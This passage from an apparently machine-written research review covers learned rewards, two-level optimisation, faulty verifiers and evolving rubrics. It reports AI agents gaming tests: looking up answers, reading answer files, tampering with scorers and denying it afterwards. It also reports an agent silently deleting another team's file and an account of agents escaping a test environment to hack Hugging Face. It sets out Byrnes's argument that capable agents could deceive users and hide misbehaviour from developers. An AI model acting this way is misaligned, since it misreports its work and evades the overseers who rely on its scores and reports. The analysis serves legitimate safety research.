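Sancaktar and colleagues use a fixed teacher, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, to write coding problems based on existing code. The same model, set to reason less, acts as the student and attempts each problem 32 times. The teacher then receives the success rate and examples of good and bad solutions, and writes a harder or easier version. Over six turns, this produces a family of related problems from each starting point. In one example, the teacher added a limit on the number of dice to a problem about counting dice combinations, and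 the success rate fell from 88% to 25%.

The researchers added 20,000 of these problems to 25,000 real ones and trained several models on the mixture. All of them did better on coding than when trained for the same number of steps on the real problems alone. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on the mixture also gave better results on most coding measures than training on 81,000 real problems. So a capable fixed teacher with good feedback can generate useful tasks, and any outer loop that trains a teacher has to improve on these results.

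The best evidence for training the proposer comes from ANCORA. In Yang's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications for programs, then writes programs with proofs that they meet the specifications. A compiler checks the proofs. Without the proposer's part of the training, the model at first scored almost as well as with both parts (36.9% against 38.6% on the main benchmark after 99 steps), but it levelled off by step 300 and was 14.4 points behind at step 499. Without the solver's part, performance fell below its starting level by step 400.

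The difference in domains may explain the disagreement. A model that has read a lot of Python can write a valid Python task without training, but valid formal specifications are much rarer. ANCORA's model had a success rate of only 0.4% on the main benchmark before Yang fine-tuned it, so its proposer had more to learn. The model also shares its parameters between the two roles, so practice at writing specifications may have improved its proofs directly. Each version ran only once, and the proposer's training signal was still difficulty, so the result doesn't show that a two-level reward is necessary.

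### Simulated environments

The methods above change the task but not how the environment responds. Real websites and software can be slow, hard to reset or risky for an agent to experiment on. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, train a language model to simulate them. Their system, DreamGym, gives the model the agent's action, the history so far, the task and similar past examples. The model reasons about what the action would do, then writes the next state and the reward. States are short text descriptions, such as a list of the items on a shopping page, instead of raw web code.

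Agents trained in DreamGym beat all the baselines by over 30% on WebArena, a set of website tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning is impractical. Where ordinary training is possible but resource-intensive, agents trained only in simulation matched those trained in the real environment. Training first in the simulator and then in the real environment improved performance by over 40% compared with training from scratch in the real environment, and used less than a tenth of the real data.

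Chen and colleagues argue in their work on DreamGym that a training environment doesn't have to be perfectly realistic as long as the experience is varied, informative and gets cause and effect right. The CartPole environments are based on a similar idea, but DreamGym's simulator has a different training signal. It learns from recorded interactions by maximising the probability of the actual next state and of a written explanation for it, and this objective doesn't include the agent's later success. DreamGym chooses tasks by how mixed the agent's successes and failures are, which is again a measure of difficulty.

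*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model's existing knowledge to imitate tool responses without access to the real tools. *GenEnv* (2025) is closer to Ferreira's framework because it treats the simulator as a policy with its own reward and trains it alongside the agent, but that reward favours environments of suitable difficulty for the agent. Unlike the CartPole search, none of these three simulators learns its responses from how well a trained agent performs in the real environment.

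These simulators can make serious prediction errors. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading language models on 400 samples from 167 environments. All seven predicted the results of actions that change the environment, such as placing an order, much less accurately than the results of actions that leave it unchanged. Errors in the simulated state can also build up unnoticed and give the agent the wrong reward.

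As with CartPole, though, a simulator's overall accuracy may not predict how well agents learn from it. A wrong product description on a simulated shopping page may do no harm, while a simulator that confirms orders the agent never placed would teach it to skip placing them. An outer loop that tested agents on the real website could identify which errors matter, but it would need a full training run for each candidate simulator. A search as large as the ones for simulated robots would take too much compute with a language-model agent, but a smaller one that starts from a simulator like DreamGym's and adjusts only a few of its settings would need much less.

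## When the measure of success is itself a proxy

An outer loop that tests agents on a real website still needs a verifier, a program that decides whether each agent placed its order correctly. If agents can fool the verifier, the outer loop may keep the rewards that lead them to do so. Premise 4 is that grounding a learned reward in verifiable outcomes limits such shortcuts. More testing reduces chance errors in the scores, but not errors caused by a faulty verifier.

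### Lucky scores

Suppose a search tries 128 rewards, as many as the longest DERL search, and each trains an agent that solves 60% of tasks. If the outer loop tests each agent on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 128 such scores is typically about 2.6 standard errors above the average, so the winning agent will appear to solve about 69% of tasks, even though it will solve only about 60% of new ones.

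Chance can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 128 rewards raised true success to 65%, it would get the highest score in only about one search in seven. With 800 tasks per agent, that would rise to about three in five. Giving every agent the same tasks also makes the comparison fairer, because an easy sample then raises every score.

DERL's scores are noisy too. In one round of a search by Cheng and colleagues, three agents trained on the same formula scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%. DERL-base picks its final formula from the last round of eight, so luck affects the choice less than if it picked from all 128. Validation and test scores also rose together during the search, so luck probably explains little of the improvement. But the same check decides success on both sets of tasks, so both scores could rise together even if the check were faulty.

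### Faulty verifiers

Suppose policy A solves 70% of tasks and never fools the verifier, while policy B solves only 50% but fools the verifier on another 30%. B scores 80% and A scores 70%, so the outer loop keeps the reward function that trained B. Testing both policies on 20,000 tasks instead of 200 would only measure the verifier's pass rate more precisely, and B would still score higher.

If an agent truly solves a share s of tasks and fools the verifier on a share f of the others, its measured score is

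m = s + f(1 − s)

With s = 0.5, B overtakes A when f exceeds 0.4. Cheating adds most to the measured success rate when real success is rare. An agent that solves 5% of tasks and fools the verifier on 10% of the rest scores 14.5%, nearly three times its true success rate. This is a problem for learned rewards, because the case for them is strongest on tasks that agents rarely solve.

Checking the verifier in advance may not reveal the problem. An audit of A's attempts would find no errors, even though the same verifier misjudges 30% of B's. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* analyses a similar problem in learned reward models, which can have a low error on their data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from that data. The paper proves that a low enough error prevents this for any given set of data, but that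 no single level of error is low enough for every set.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, since they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. In a two-level search, loopholes penalise the rewards that train honest agents like A.

### Reward hacking at both levels

The definition of a hackable pair of rewards by Skalse and colleagues describes this situation exactly. In symbols, the set of available policies must contain π and π′ such that

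J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Let J₁ be the measured score, J₂ true success, π policy A and π′ policy B. Then 0.7 < 0.8 and 0.7 > 0.5, so the pair is hackable.

In the inner loop, the learned reward is a proxy for the success measure. By the theorem in the first section, this pair is nearly always hackable. That is tolerable because the outer loop tests the trained agent and can drop a reward that produces a bad agent. In the outer loop, the success measure is itself a proxy for what the designer wants, and no further loop checks that pair.

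Comparing only a finite number of agents doesn't guarantee that the outer loop is safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, but this doesn't make any particular test unhackable. A search with 128 agents has 8,128 pairs of agents, and a test that puts even one pair in the wrong order is hackable. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help either, because the general theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score.

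Small differences in what the designer wants can also decide whether a proxy is safe. In another version of the cleaning-robot example, the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. This proxy is unhackable, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen's true value is 3, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

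Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that training would probably never find. *Correlated Proxies* instead compares the policy that is best for the proxy with a base policy. With the highest possible measured score, B would count as reward hacking under this definition if the agent had solved 60% of tasks before training, but not if it had solved 40%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict, and proves that the rewards its method repairs can't be hackable in this sense. For someone choosing between A and B, though, the stricter definition is more useful, because B's true success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's whatever the agent's success rate was before training.

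Hackable pairs don't always lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

### Rewards tuned by hand

People who tune rewards by trial and error are running an informal outer loop, and their mistakes suggest what an automatic one might do. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward this way.

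Booth and colleagues used a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid from Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, in which the success measure is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards with different discount factors and learning rates. The rank correlation of the rewards between settings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The top of the ranking matters more than the rest, because most of these rewards would never win a search, but the top also changed. The best reward for one setting generally beat the top three from another in that setting.

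Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 rewards, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. With one reward, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over their whole training, but A2C agents averaged only 107.

The researchers then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted, meaning that a reward they had rejected did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is rather harsh, because a reward has to be close to the best with all three algorithms to pass.

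More worryingly, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants had ranked the states by how good they seemed, without considering that the agent adds up its rewards over time.

The success measure was accurate in this study, so a faulty measure can't explain these failures. An automatic search can reduce overfitting by varying the learner, as the CartPole searches did, but it can still miss a bad reward if it tests agents on too narrow a range of tasks. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

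### How often agents exploit tests

Policy B cheats on 37.5% of the tasks it passes. Kouremetis (2026) found almost the same rate in *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode. The study ran 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. With the basic prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from files in the test system. For some models, cheating inflated the score fivefold.

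The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates of cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 cybersecurity test runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When asked afterwards, most models did not admit to doing anything wrong. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) warns that cheating can make tests overstate what a model can do.

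Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that undermines it. It reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

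The low rates show that an agent can be capable without cheating often. They are less reassuring for an outer loop, which trains many more versions of an agent on new rewards and keeps the one with the highest score. A rare tendency to cheat could become common if it raises that score.

Training on a faulty verifier can cause cheating, as in the train puzzles, where a small model learned to recite labels. But agents can also cheat without such training during the experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could have copied anyone.

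### Keeping the agent away from the success measure

The main defence of the two-level approach is that the agent trains on the learned reward and never on the success measure. The outer loop uses the measure only to grade finished agents, so very little information about it reaches the agent. DERL's outer loop receives eight scores per round and at most 128 per search, while an ordinary training run with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks receives 800 results in a single pass.

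This makes some kinds of cheating much harder. Picking one of 128 fixed rewards conveys at most seven bits about the success measure, far too little to give an agent the answers to 200 test tasks. However, a single bit is enough to choose B's reward over A's, so the outer loop can still select B's reward if B has already learned to cheat in the inner loop.

Suppose one proposed reward in 50 trains an agent like B, and the rest train agents like A. A round of eight proposals then has a 15% chance of including a reward that trains an agent like B, and a search of 128 has a 92% chance. If exactly one appears in a round of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the proposer becomes more likely to write similar rewards. The separation delays the problem, which becomes more likely as the search gets longer.

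This happened in the experiment by Lupu and colleagues described in an earlier section. Their agents only copied pairs of states and actions and never received the score, yet the outer loop found examples that exploited a fault in the simulator's physics. A search with language models covers far fewer candidates, which offers some protection, but language models are often already able to cheat before the search begins.

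In DERL, the separation is also incomplete. The primitive g₁ is the same success check that the outer loop uses, so any formula that includes it trains the agent directly on the success measure, though on different tasks. If the check has a systematic flaw, the agent can learn to exploit it in the inner loop, and the outer loop will then reward the exploit. Ferreira's suggestion of grounding the learned reward in verifiable outcomes has the same weakness unless the outer loop uses a different verifier. Premise 4 therefore holds only for shortcuts that the verifier can detect.

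An agent that can use a computer may also try to find the test that measures its success. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The designer therefore has to keep the success measure out of training and also keep the agent away from the computers that calculate it.

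### Remedies

#### Several verifiers

An obvious remedy is to use more than one verifier. Suppose a second verifier is as easy to fool as the first but makes its errors independently. If an answer must pass both, B fools them on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of its failures. B's score then drops to 68%, which is lower than A's.

B's score depends on how the verdicts are combined. With three such verifiers and a majority vote, B would fool at least two of them on 64.8% of its failures and score 82.4%, more than with one verifier. If all three had to accept an answer, B would score 60.8%, but this rule would also reject more correct answers if the verifiers sometimes reject them by mistake.

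Independence is hard to achieve. In LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls choose rewards by a vote among three programs, but one language model writes all three from the same task description, so they could share a misunderstanding. The renaming test in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles is a better example to follow, because it checks a property that a list of labels lacks.

#### Readable rewards

DERL's rewards are short formulas, so a person can inspect them before using them, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. This would catch a reward that plainly pays for the wrong thing. Predicting what an agent will learn from a formula is harder. In the second round of one ALFWorld search, the proposer wrote a formula that simplifies to

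g₁ + 0.2g₂ + 0.6g₃ − 5g₄ − 5

where g₁ is success and the others are step scores for the early, middle and late parts of an attempt. A success with perfect step scores earns −8.2, while a failure with step scores of zero earns −5. Most people would reject this formula, yet its agent succeeded on 89.8% of validation tasks, the joint highest score in the first four rounds. Perhaps the agent learned to mislabel its late actions, which would bring g₄ down to zero at no cost to the task. After that, success would again make a difference to the reward.

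Reading the formula also can't reveal a fault in the success check. The simplest reward, g₁ alone, looks harmless, but an agent trained on it would still learn to cheat if the check were easy to fool.

#### Hidden tests and audits

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Hidden tasks like these expose lucky scores and memorised answers. A hidden test can expose B only if it also judges success in a different or better way.

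Another option is to make cheating easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a benchmark of command-line and coding tasks by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This avoids relying on human inspectors or language-model judges, who can miss cheating. An outer loop could subtract points each time an agent used a planted loophole, but it might then favour agents that recognise and avoid the planted loopholes while exploiting others.

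Reading the winning agent's attempts may be the useful check that takes the least work. If an auditor read ten of B's passes at random and recognised every cheat, the chance of finding no cheats would be 0.625¹⁰, or about 1%. Auditing all 128 agents on 200 tasks each would require reading 25,600 attempts, but the designer only has to audit agents whose rewards are about to be kept. But if the search continues after each failed audit, it will gradually select for agents that can pass an audit.

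When a search shows earlier candidates to a language model, removing known cheats from the record seems safer than marking them as failures. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, and most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. ARBO, the search system that stores every candidate in files, might spread cheats in the same way, even with low scores attached. This is only a plausible extension, because Vaid's agents were solving tasks rather than writing rewards.

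#### Safety terms

A designer can also put a penalty for cheating in the outer objective:

score = measured success − λ × share of attempts with detected cheating

B cheats on 30% of tasks. With λ = 1 and perfect detection, its score falls from 80% to 50%, well below A's 70%. If the detector caught only a third of the cheating, B's score would fall to 70%, tying with A. The formula doesn't penalise undetected cheating, so a strong search may replace cheating that the detector catches with cheating that it misses.

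Kouremetis found such a shift when trying to prevent cheating with instructions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With this prompt, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the methods shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. For four models, a stricter prompt increased cheating.

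### What the agent comes to pursue

Even with a perfect verifier, a high score on the tested tasks doesn't show what the agent has learned to aim for. In the five-cell corridor, the goal was always in cell 4, so an agent that heads for the goal and one that always goes right both succeed every time. If the goal moves to cell 0, the second agent walks away from it. An outer loop that never moves the goal will score a reward that produces the first agent no higher than one that produces the second.

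*Why do models task game* uses a more realistic example. A coding agent has to make a chart render in under 150 milliseconds and look right, but the automatic checks on submitted code test neither requirement. If the outer loop counted accepted submissions, an agent that tried to meet the requirements would score the same as one that only tried to get its work accepted. A separate script tests both requirements, so including its results in the success measure would distinguish the two agents.

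The learned reward doesn't show what the agent is aiming for either. The best reward for Sorg's short-lived agent penalised eating fish, the food that the designer valued most. If an agent came to value what it was rewarded for and dislike what it was penalised for, it would avoid eating fish even if it later had time to learn to catch them. A language model starts with habits and knowledge from its earlier training, so a learned reward might only strengthen some of them. DERL's experiments measured success on new tasks, which can't show whether the agents were aiming at the task, the step scores or the success check.

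Some evidence suggests that exposure to one cheat makes agents more likely to misbehave in other situations. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no earlier solutions to copy. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat before, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These agents had only read about a cheat and had not trained on it. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

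Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The two-level approach fits the first half of this advice well, because it judges a reward by the agent it produces. The validation has to include situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour, such as a corridor with the goal at the other end. The agent that deleted another team's file would look successful on any test that measured only free space, so catching it would require the test's designer to think of the other team's files.

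## Open-ended problems without a fixed test of success

Once somebody thinks of the other team's files, the designer can add them to the test. But with some problems, people keep discovering new things that matter, often only after they see a result. Premise 5 is that learned rewards will eventually help agents with these problems too.

### What makes a problem open-ended

An *open-ended problem* is one for which nobody can write a complete test of success in advance. A complete test accepts every output that achieves the goal and rejects every output that doesn't. Being open-ended is different from being long (taking many steps), hard (agents rarely succeed) or sparsely rewarded (agents seldom get a reward along the way). For example, choosing a title for a talk is short and fairly easy, but nobody can write a program that separates all the good titles from the bad ones.

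Proving a given theorem is a closed problem, however hard the theorem is. Once the theorem is stated in a formal language, a proof checker can test whether a proof is correct. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

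Writing a useful research report is an open-ended problem. A program can check that the links work, and a language model can check whether each source supports the claim that cites it. A report can pass both checks and still leave out a study that the reader needed but may not have known to ask for.

The choice of which question to study is even harder to test. A question's value depends on answers that nobody has yet, and researchers may still disagree about that value once they have the answers. In practice, people often replace this problem with a closed one. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains critics to predict which machine-learning ideas will work, then tries their predictions as a reward for a model that proposes ideas. The proposals compete on benchmark tasks in 11 domains, so somebody has already decided what is worth improving.

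Silver and Sutton similarly distinguish closed problems, which have a single precise reward, from open-ended ones, which have many ill-defined rewards. But they also say AlphaProof and DeepSeek's methods can solve open-ended problems. Under the stricter definition, a formal theorem or a competition question with a known answer is closed.

### The outer loop needs a score

In the two-level problem, the outer loop maximises F, the trained agent's success. If nobody has defined F, the outer loop has nothing to maximise, however much computing power is available.

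A partial definition isn't enough either. Suppose one reward trains an agent that supports 95% of its claims and satisfies 40% of its readers. Another trains an agent that supports 85% of its claims and satisfies 60%. If the success measure gives weight w to supported claims and 1 − w to satisfied readers, the first reward wins when

0.95w + 0.40(1 − w) > 0.85w + 0.60(1 − w)

which means w > 2/3. More training runs would measure the four percentages more precisely, but they can't tell the designer what w should be. Letting the outer loop choose w as well would make things worse. It would set w to 1 and keep the first reward, simply because 95% is the biggest of the four numbers.

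Two-level optimisation can't define success for an open-ended problem by itself, so someone has to supply a measure. Researchers have tried several.

### User feedback above, measurements below

Silver and Sutton propose asking the user to judge the result. They object to training on what they call *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, like a judge who rates a cake recipe without baking it. They think this limits performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the agent's environment. People can be part of that environment, for example by eating the cake and saying whether it tasted good.

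The proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward produced by a neural network, which observes the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For someone learning Spanish, it might be exam results. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes to raise that satisfaction. If the network gave too much weight to steps and the agent kept sending an exhausted user out for walks, the user's complaints would lead the network to reduce that weight.

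Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's only real objective and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that helps the agent achieve it. This is an instance of the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction in place of reproductive fitness.

A little human feedback could guide a lot of learning. A user who gave one rating a week would supply 52 in a year, while a watch that recorded heart rate every minute would supply more than 500,000 readings. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, so 52 of them might be enough to choose between a few ways of combining the measurements, but not to train a large network. Most of the network's knowledge would have to come from other users, who may want different things.

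Silver and Sutton offer this as a sketch, with no experiment. Grounded signals also don't guarantee good outcomes. Their list includes likes and profit, which an agent can raise without doing anyone any good, and a Spanish tutor can raise exam results by drilling past papers. Signals can also arrive too early to reflect an outcome. The clicks that OpenAI partly blames for GPT-4o's flattery, for example, could come before users had acted on any advice.

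### Byrnes's objection

Some researchers think the proposal fails for a deeper reason. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that badly specified rewards will again be a serious, unsolved problem in future agents, because reward functions are code and not natural language. Against a design like Silver and Sutton's, the full argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A reward function can respond only to something measurable, such as a rating, a tone of voice or a heart rate.
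2. An agent that plans well will find ways to raise the measurement without helping the user. It could flatter, frighten or deceive the user, or tamper with the device that records the rating.
3. Letting feedback choose among many rewards doesn't help if they all have this flaw. An agent that maximised fitness readings might force the user to exercise, and changing the mix of readings would only change what it forced the user to do.
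4. Training on approval teaches the agent what users approve of. This is knowledge about users, and an agent can have it without caring about them.
5. Developers usually fix a bad reward after they see bad behaviour. A capable agent would expect this and hide the behaviour until nobody could stop it.

The argument is about future agents that learn almost everything from rewards and make long-term plans in the real world. It applies less to current language models, which get much of their behaviour from imitating human text. A short reinforcement-learning run after pretraining leaves most of that behaviour in place, though longer runs may leave less.

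Premise 1 is close to a definition, and the previous section gave plenty of evidence for premise 2, so the crux is premise 3. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly every proxy is hackable, which is much weaker than the claim that the best policy for every available reward is dangerous. The stronger claim seems plausible for an agent with few limits on what it can do, but much less so for one that can only suggest walks.

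Premise 4 is a claim about how agents generalise, which nobody can yet predict with confidence. As with the two corridor agents in the previous section, an agent that cares about its user and one that only seeks approval would get the same ratings until the two aims required different actions.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that developers can't build capable agents without reducing reward hacking, so they will develop the tools to control it along with the capabilities. This is probably right about failures that show up in testing, since an agent that fakes its results isn't much use. But it doesn't address premise 5, which is about failures the agent has a reason to conceal.

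Another reply relies on continual learning. An agent that never stops learning gets corrected after each new kind of action, so no situation stays unfamiliar for long. But the correction comes too late if the action is irreversible, such as the agent copying itself to a computer its developers don't control.

It also isn't obvious that an agent would pursue the feedback signal itself. An agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button on the wall may come to want the button pressed and have no interest in short-circuiting the wire behind it, just as a person can know exactly what an addictive drug would feel like and still refuse it. This makes tampering with the signal less likely, but the agent could still pressure the person who presses the button. It may also be hard to give the agent the right level of understanding, because a less intelligent agent might settle for a video of the button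 and a more intelligent one might short-circuit the wire after all.

The reply most relevant to two-level learning is that people learn partly from rewards such as pleasure and pain, yet many still care about others, so some reward must be able to produce an agent that cares about others. Evolution, an outer loop that ran over many lifetimes, shaped much of that reward in people, so perhaps designers should also do more of the learning outside the agent.

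This is encouraging for outer loops in general, but it only weakly supports using user satisfaction as the outer objective. Evolution selected for reproduction, and concern for others was at most a means to that. Nobody knows how to specify the part of the human reward function that produces this concern, or whether an outer loop that maximised user satisfaction would find anything similar.

### Two-level preference training

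People's preferences can also enter the upper level as data that someone collected in advance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, use this approach for objectives that conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. Each objective has a fixed reward model, and the outer loop learns how much weight each one should get for a given prompt. Their system, MEAL, repeats four steps:

1. A small network reads the prompt and outputs weights that add up to 1.
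2. The language model receives these weights as an extra input and writes responses. MEAL keeps the 70% with the highest scores.
3. The inner loop makes the kept responses more likely, given the weights.
4. The outer loop changes the small network so that its weights also make those responses more likely. At the same time, it pulls the weights towards reference values.

The reference weight for objective k is

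w̃ₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / Σₗ exp(rₗ/τ)

where rₖ is the response's score from reward model k and τ is 0.5 in the main experiments. If a response scores 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, the reference weights are 0.88 and 0.12. These weights describe what the response is already good at, which may not be what the user needs. If someone asked how to treat a burn and the model politely refused, the reference weights would favour harmlessness.

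Xu and colleagues tested MEAL on summaries of Reddit posts with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and on open-ended dialogue with a 4-billion-parameter one. MEAL usually achieved better trade-offs between objectives than the other methods, though it only matched Reward Soups on one pair of summary scores. Training with weights taken directly from the reward models worked worse than training with random weights, so those weights are a poor guide on their own.

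The reward models that selected the training responses also scored the final ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns about a milder version of this problem. If human approval is used both to train and to test a reward model, failures in the two will be correlated, so the test will tend to miss them. Independent human ratings would be a much better test of whether people want MEAL's trade-offs.

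### Judges that change during training

For essays and reports, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language-model judge applies to each response. Fixed rubrics tend to become less useful as training goes on. *EvoRS* distinguishes three ways this happens: the agent learns to exploit the rubric, it starts writing responses that the criteria don't cover, or its responses all get nearly the same score. Several systems therefore revise the rubric during training.

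#### Meta Policy Optimization

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, compare their method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), to a senior instructor supervising a junior one. Both instructors are language models. The junior instructor scores a student's essays. After every ten batches, the senior instructor reads some of the essays, their scores and the current rubric. It looks for scoring mistakes and loopholes, suggests more detailed criteria, and merges the suggestions into a new rubric.

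The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, trained on about 26,000 writing tasks while the rubric changed 40 times. GPT-4o then compared pairs of essays from different models. The table gives the resulting chess-style Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a column.

| Source of the rubric | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Revised during training (MPO) | 1,168 | 1,244 |
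| Written by experts | 1,084 | 706 |
| Basic starting prompt | 984 | 1,111 |
| Optimised with GPT-4o's help | 970 | 1,050 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

The experts' rubric failed badly with the larger judge. The student learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed, but all three runs used the same random seed. Students in the MPO runs also produced title-only essays, and some answered in Chinese, but the senior instructor detected this and changed the rubric.

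MPO, using only one training run, also beat a rubric that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 runs. The hand refinement was a two-level search with people as the outer loop. With the larger judge, MPO was rated 1,064 and the hand-refined rubric 1,003, which corresponds to MPO winning about 59% of comparisons.

MPO has no outer success measure, however. It doesn't score a new rubric by the essays that result from training on it, so the rubric's quality depends entirely on the senior instructor's judgement. In the summarisation experiments, an outer loop would have kept a different method depending on which measure it used. MPO's summaries of US legislation were closer to human-written ones than any other method's, but GPT-4o preferred the summaries from training on a rubric that it had helped to write. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own criteria, though they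 haven't tested this.

#### Evolving rubrics for research reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write research reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web on each question and writes a starting rubric. During training, it compares the agent's reports on that question and adds criteria to the rubric. Some reward useful information found in one of the reports. Others penalise behaviour such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

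The judge gives each criterion a mark Jₖ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the report's score is

S = Σₖ wₖJₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

A rubric might give a weight of 2 to the main finding, 1 to its limitations and −1 to copying. If a report states the finding, half covers the limitations and copies its sources, it scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5. Without the copying, it would score 0.83.

To keep the list short, the system drops any new criterion on which all the reports get the same mark, and keeps those with the most varied marks. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences between the reports' marks, but it can discard the most important criteria. With eight reports, a criterion that four of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that only a single report meets has 0.33 and so ranks lower. If every report overlooks a crucial study, a criterion about that study has a standard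 deviation of zero, so the system drops it. The starting rubric stays in place throughout, which gives some protection if the initial search found the study.

On four benchmarks for long reports, DR Tulu averaged 65.6, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average by at most 2 points, though this gap was still growing as training continued. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on good rubrics, whether or not they evolve. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better reports on the benchmarks.

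On the same benchmarks, skill at closed problems seemed to carry over poorly to open-ended ones. Two 7-billion-parameter search agents trained on short questions with known answers averaged 15 and 10, while Qwen3-8B, with the same search tools as DR Tulu but none of its training, averaged 32. Part of the difference is due to format, since the two agents don't give citations. By contrast, reinforcement learning on only long reports raised DR Tulu's average on short questions from 58.0 to 61.3.

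#### What decides whether a revision is better

Shao and colleagues keep the criteria that distinguish between the agent's reports, but a criterion can do this without being important. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues measure success using the weights that people give the criteria, but shift the training reward towards criteria that the agent can currently learn from. As in the optimal reward problem, only the reward adapts to the learner.

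*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* removes human annotation altogether. It rewards a rubric writer when its criteria lead a small, fixed judge to rank a pair of the agent's own outputs correctly. But the method still has to assume which output in each pair is better, and if that assumption is wrong, the rubric writer will learn the mistake.

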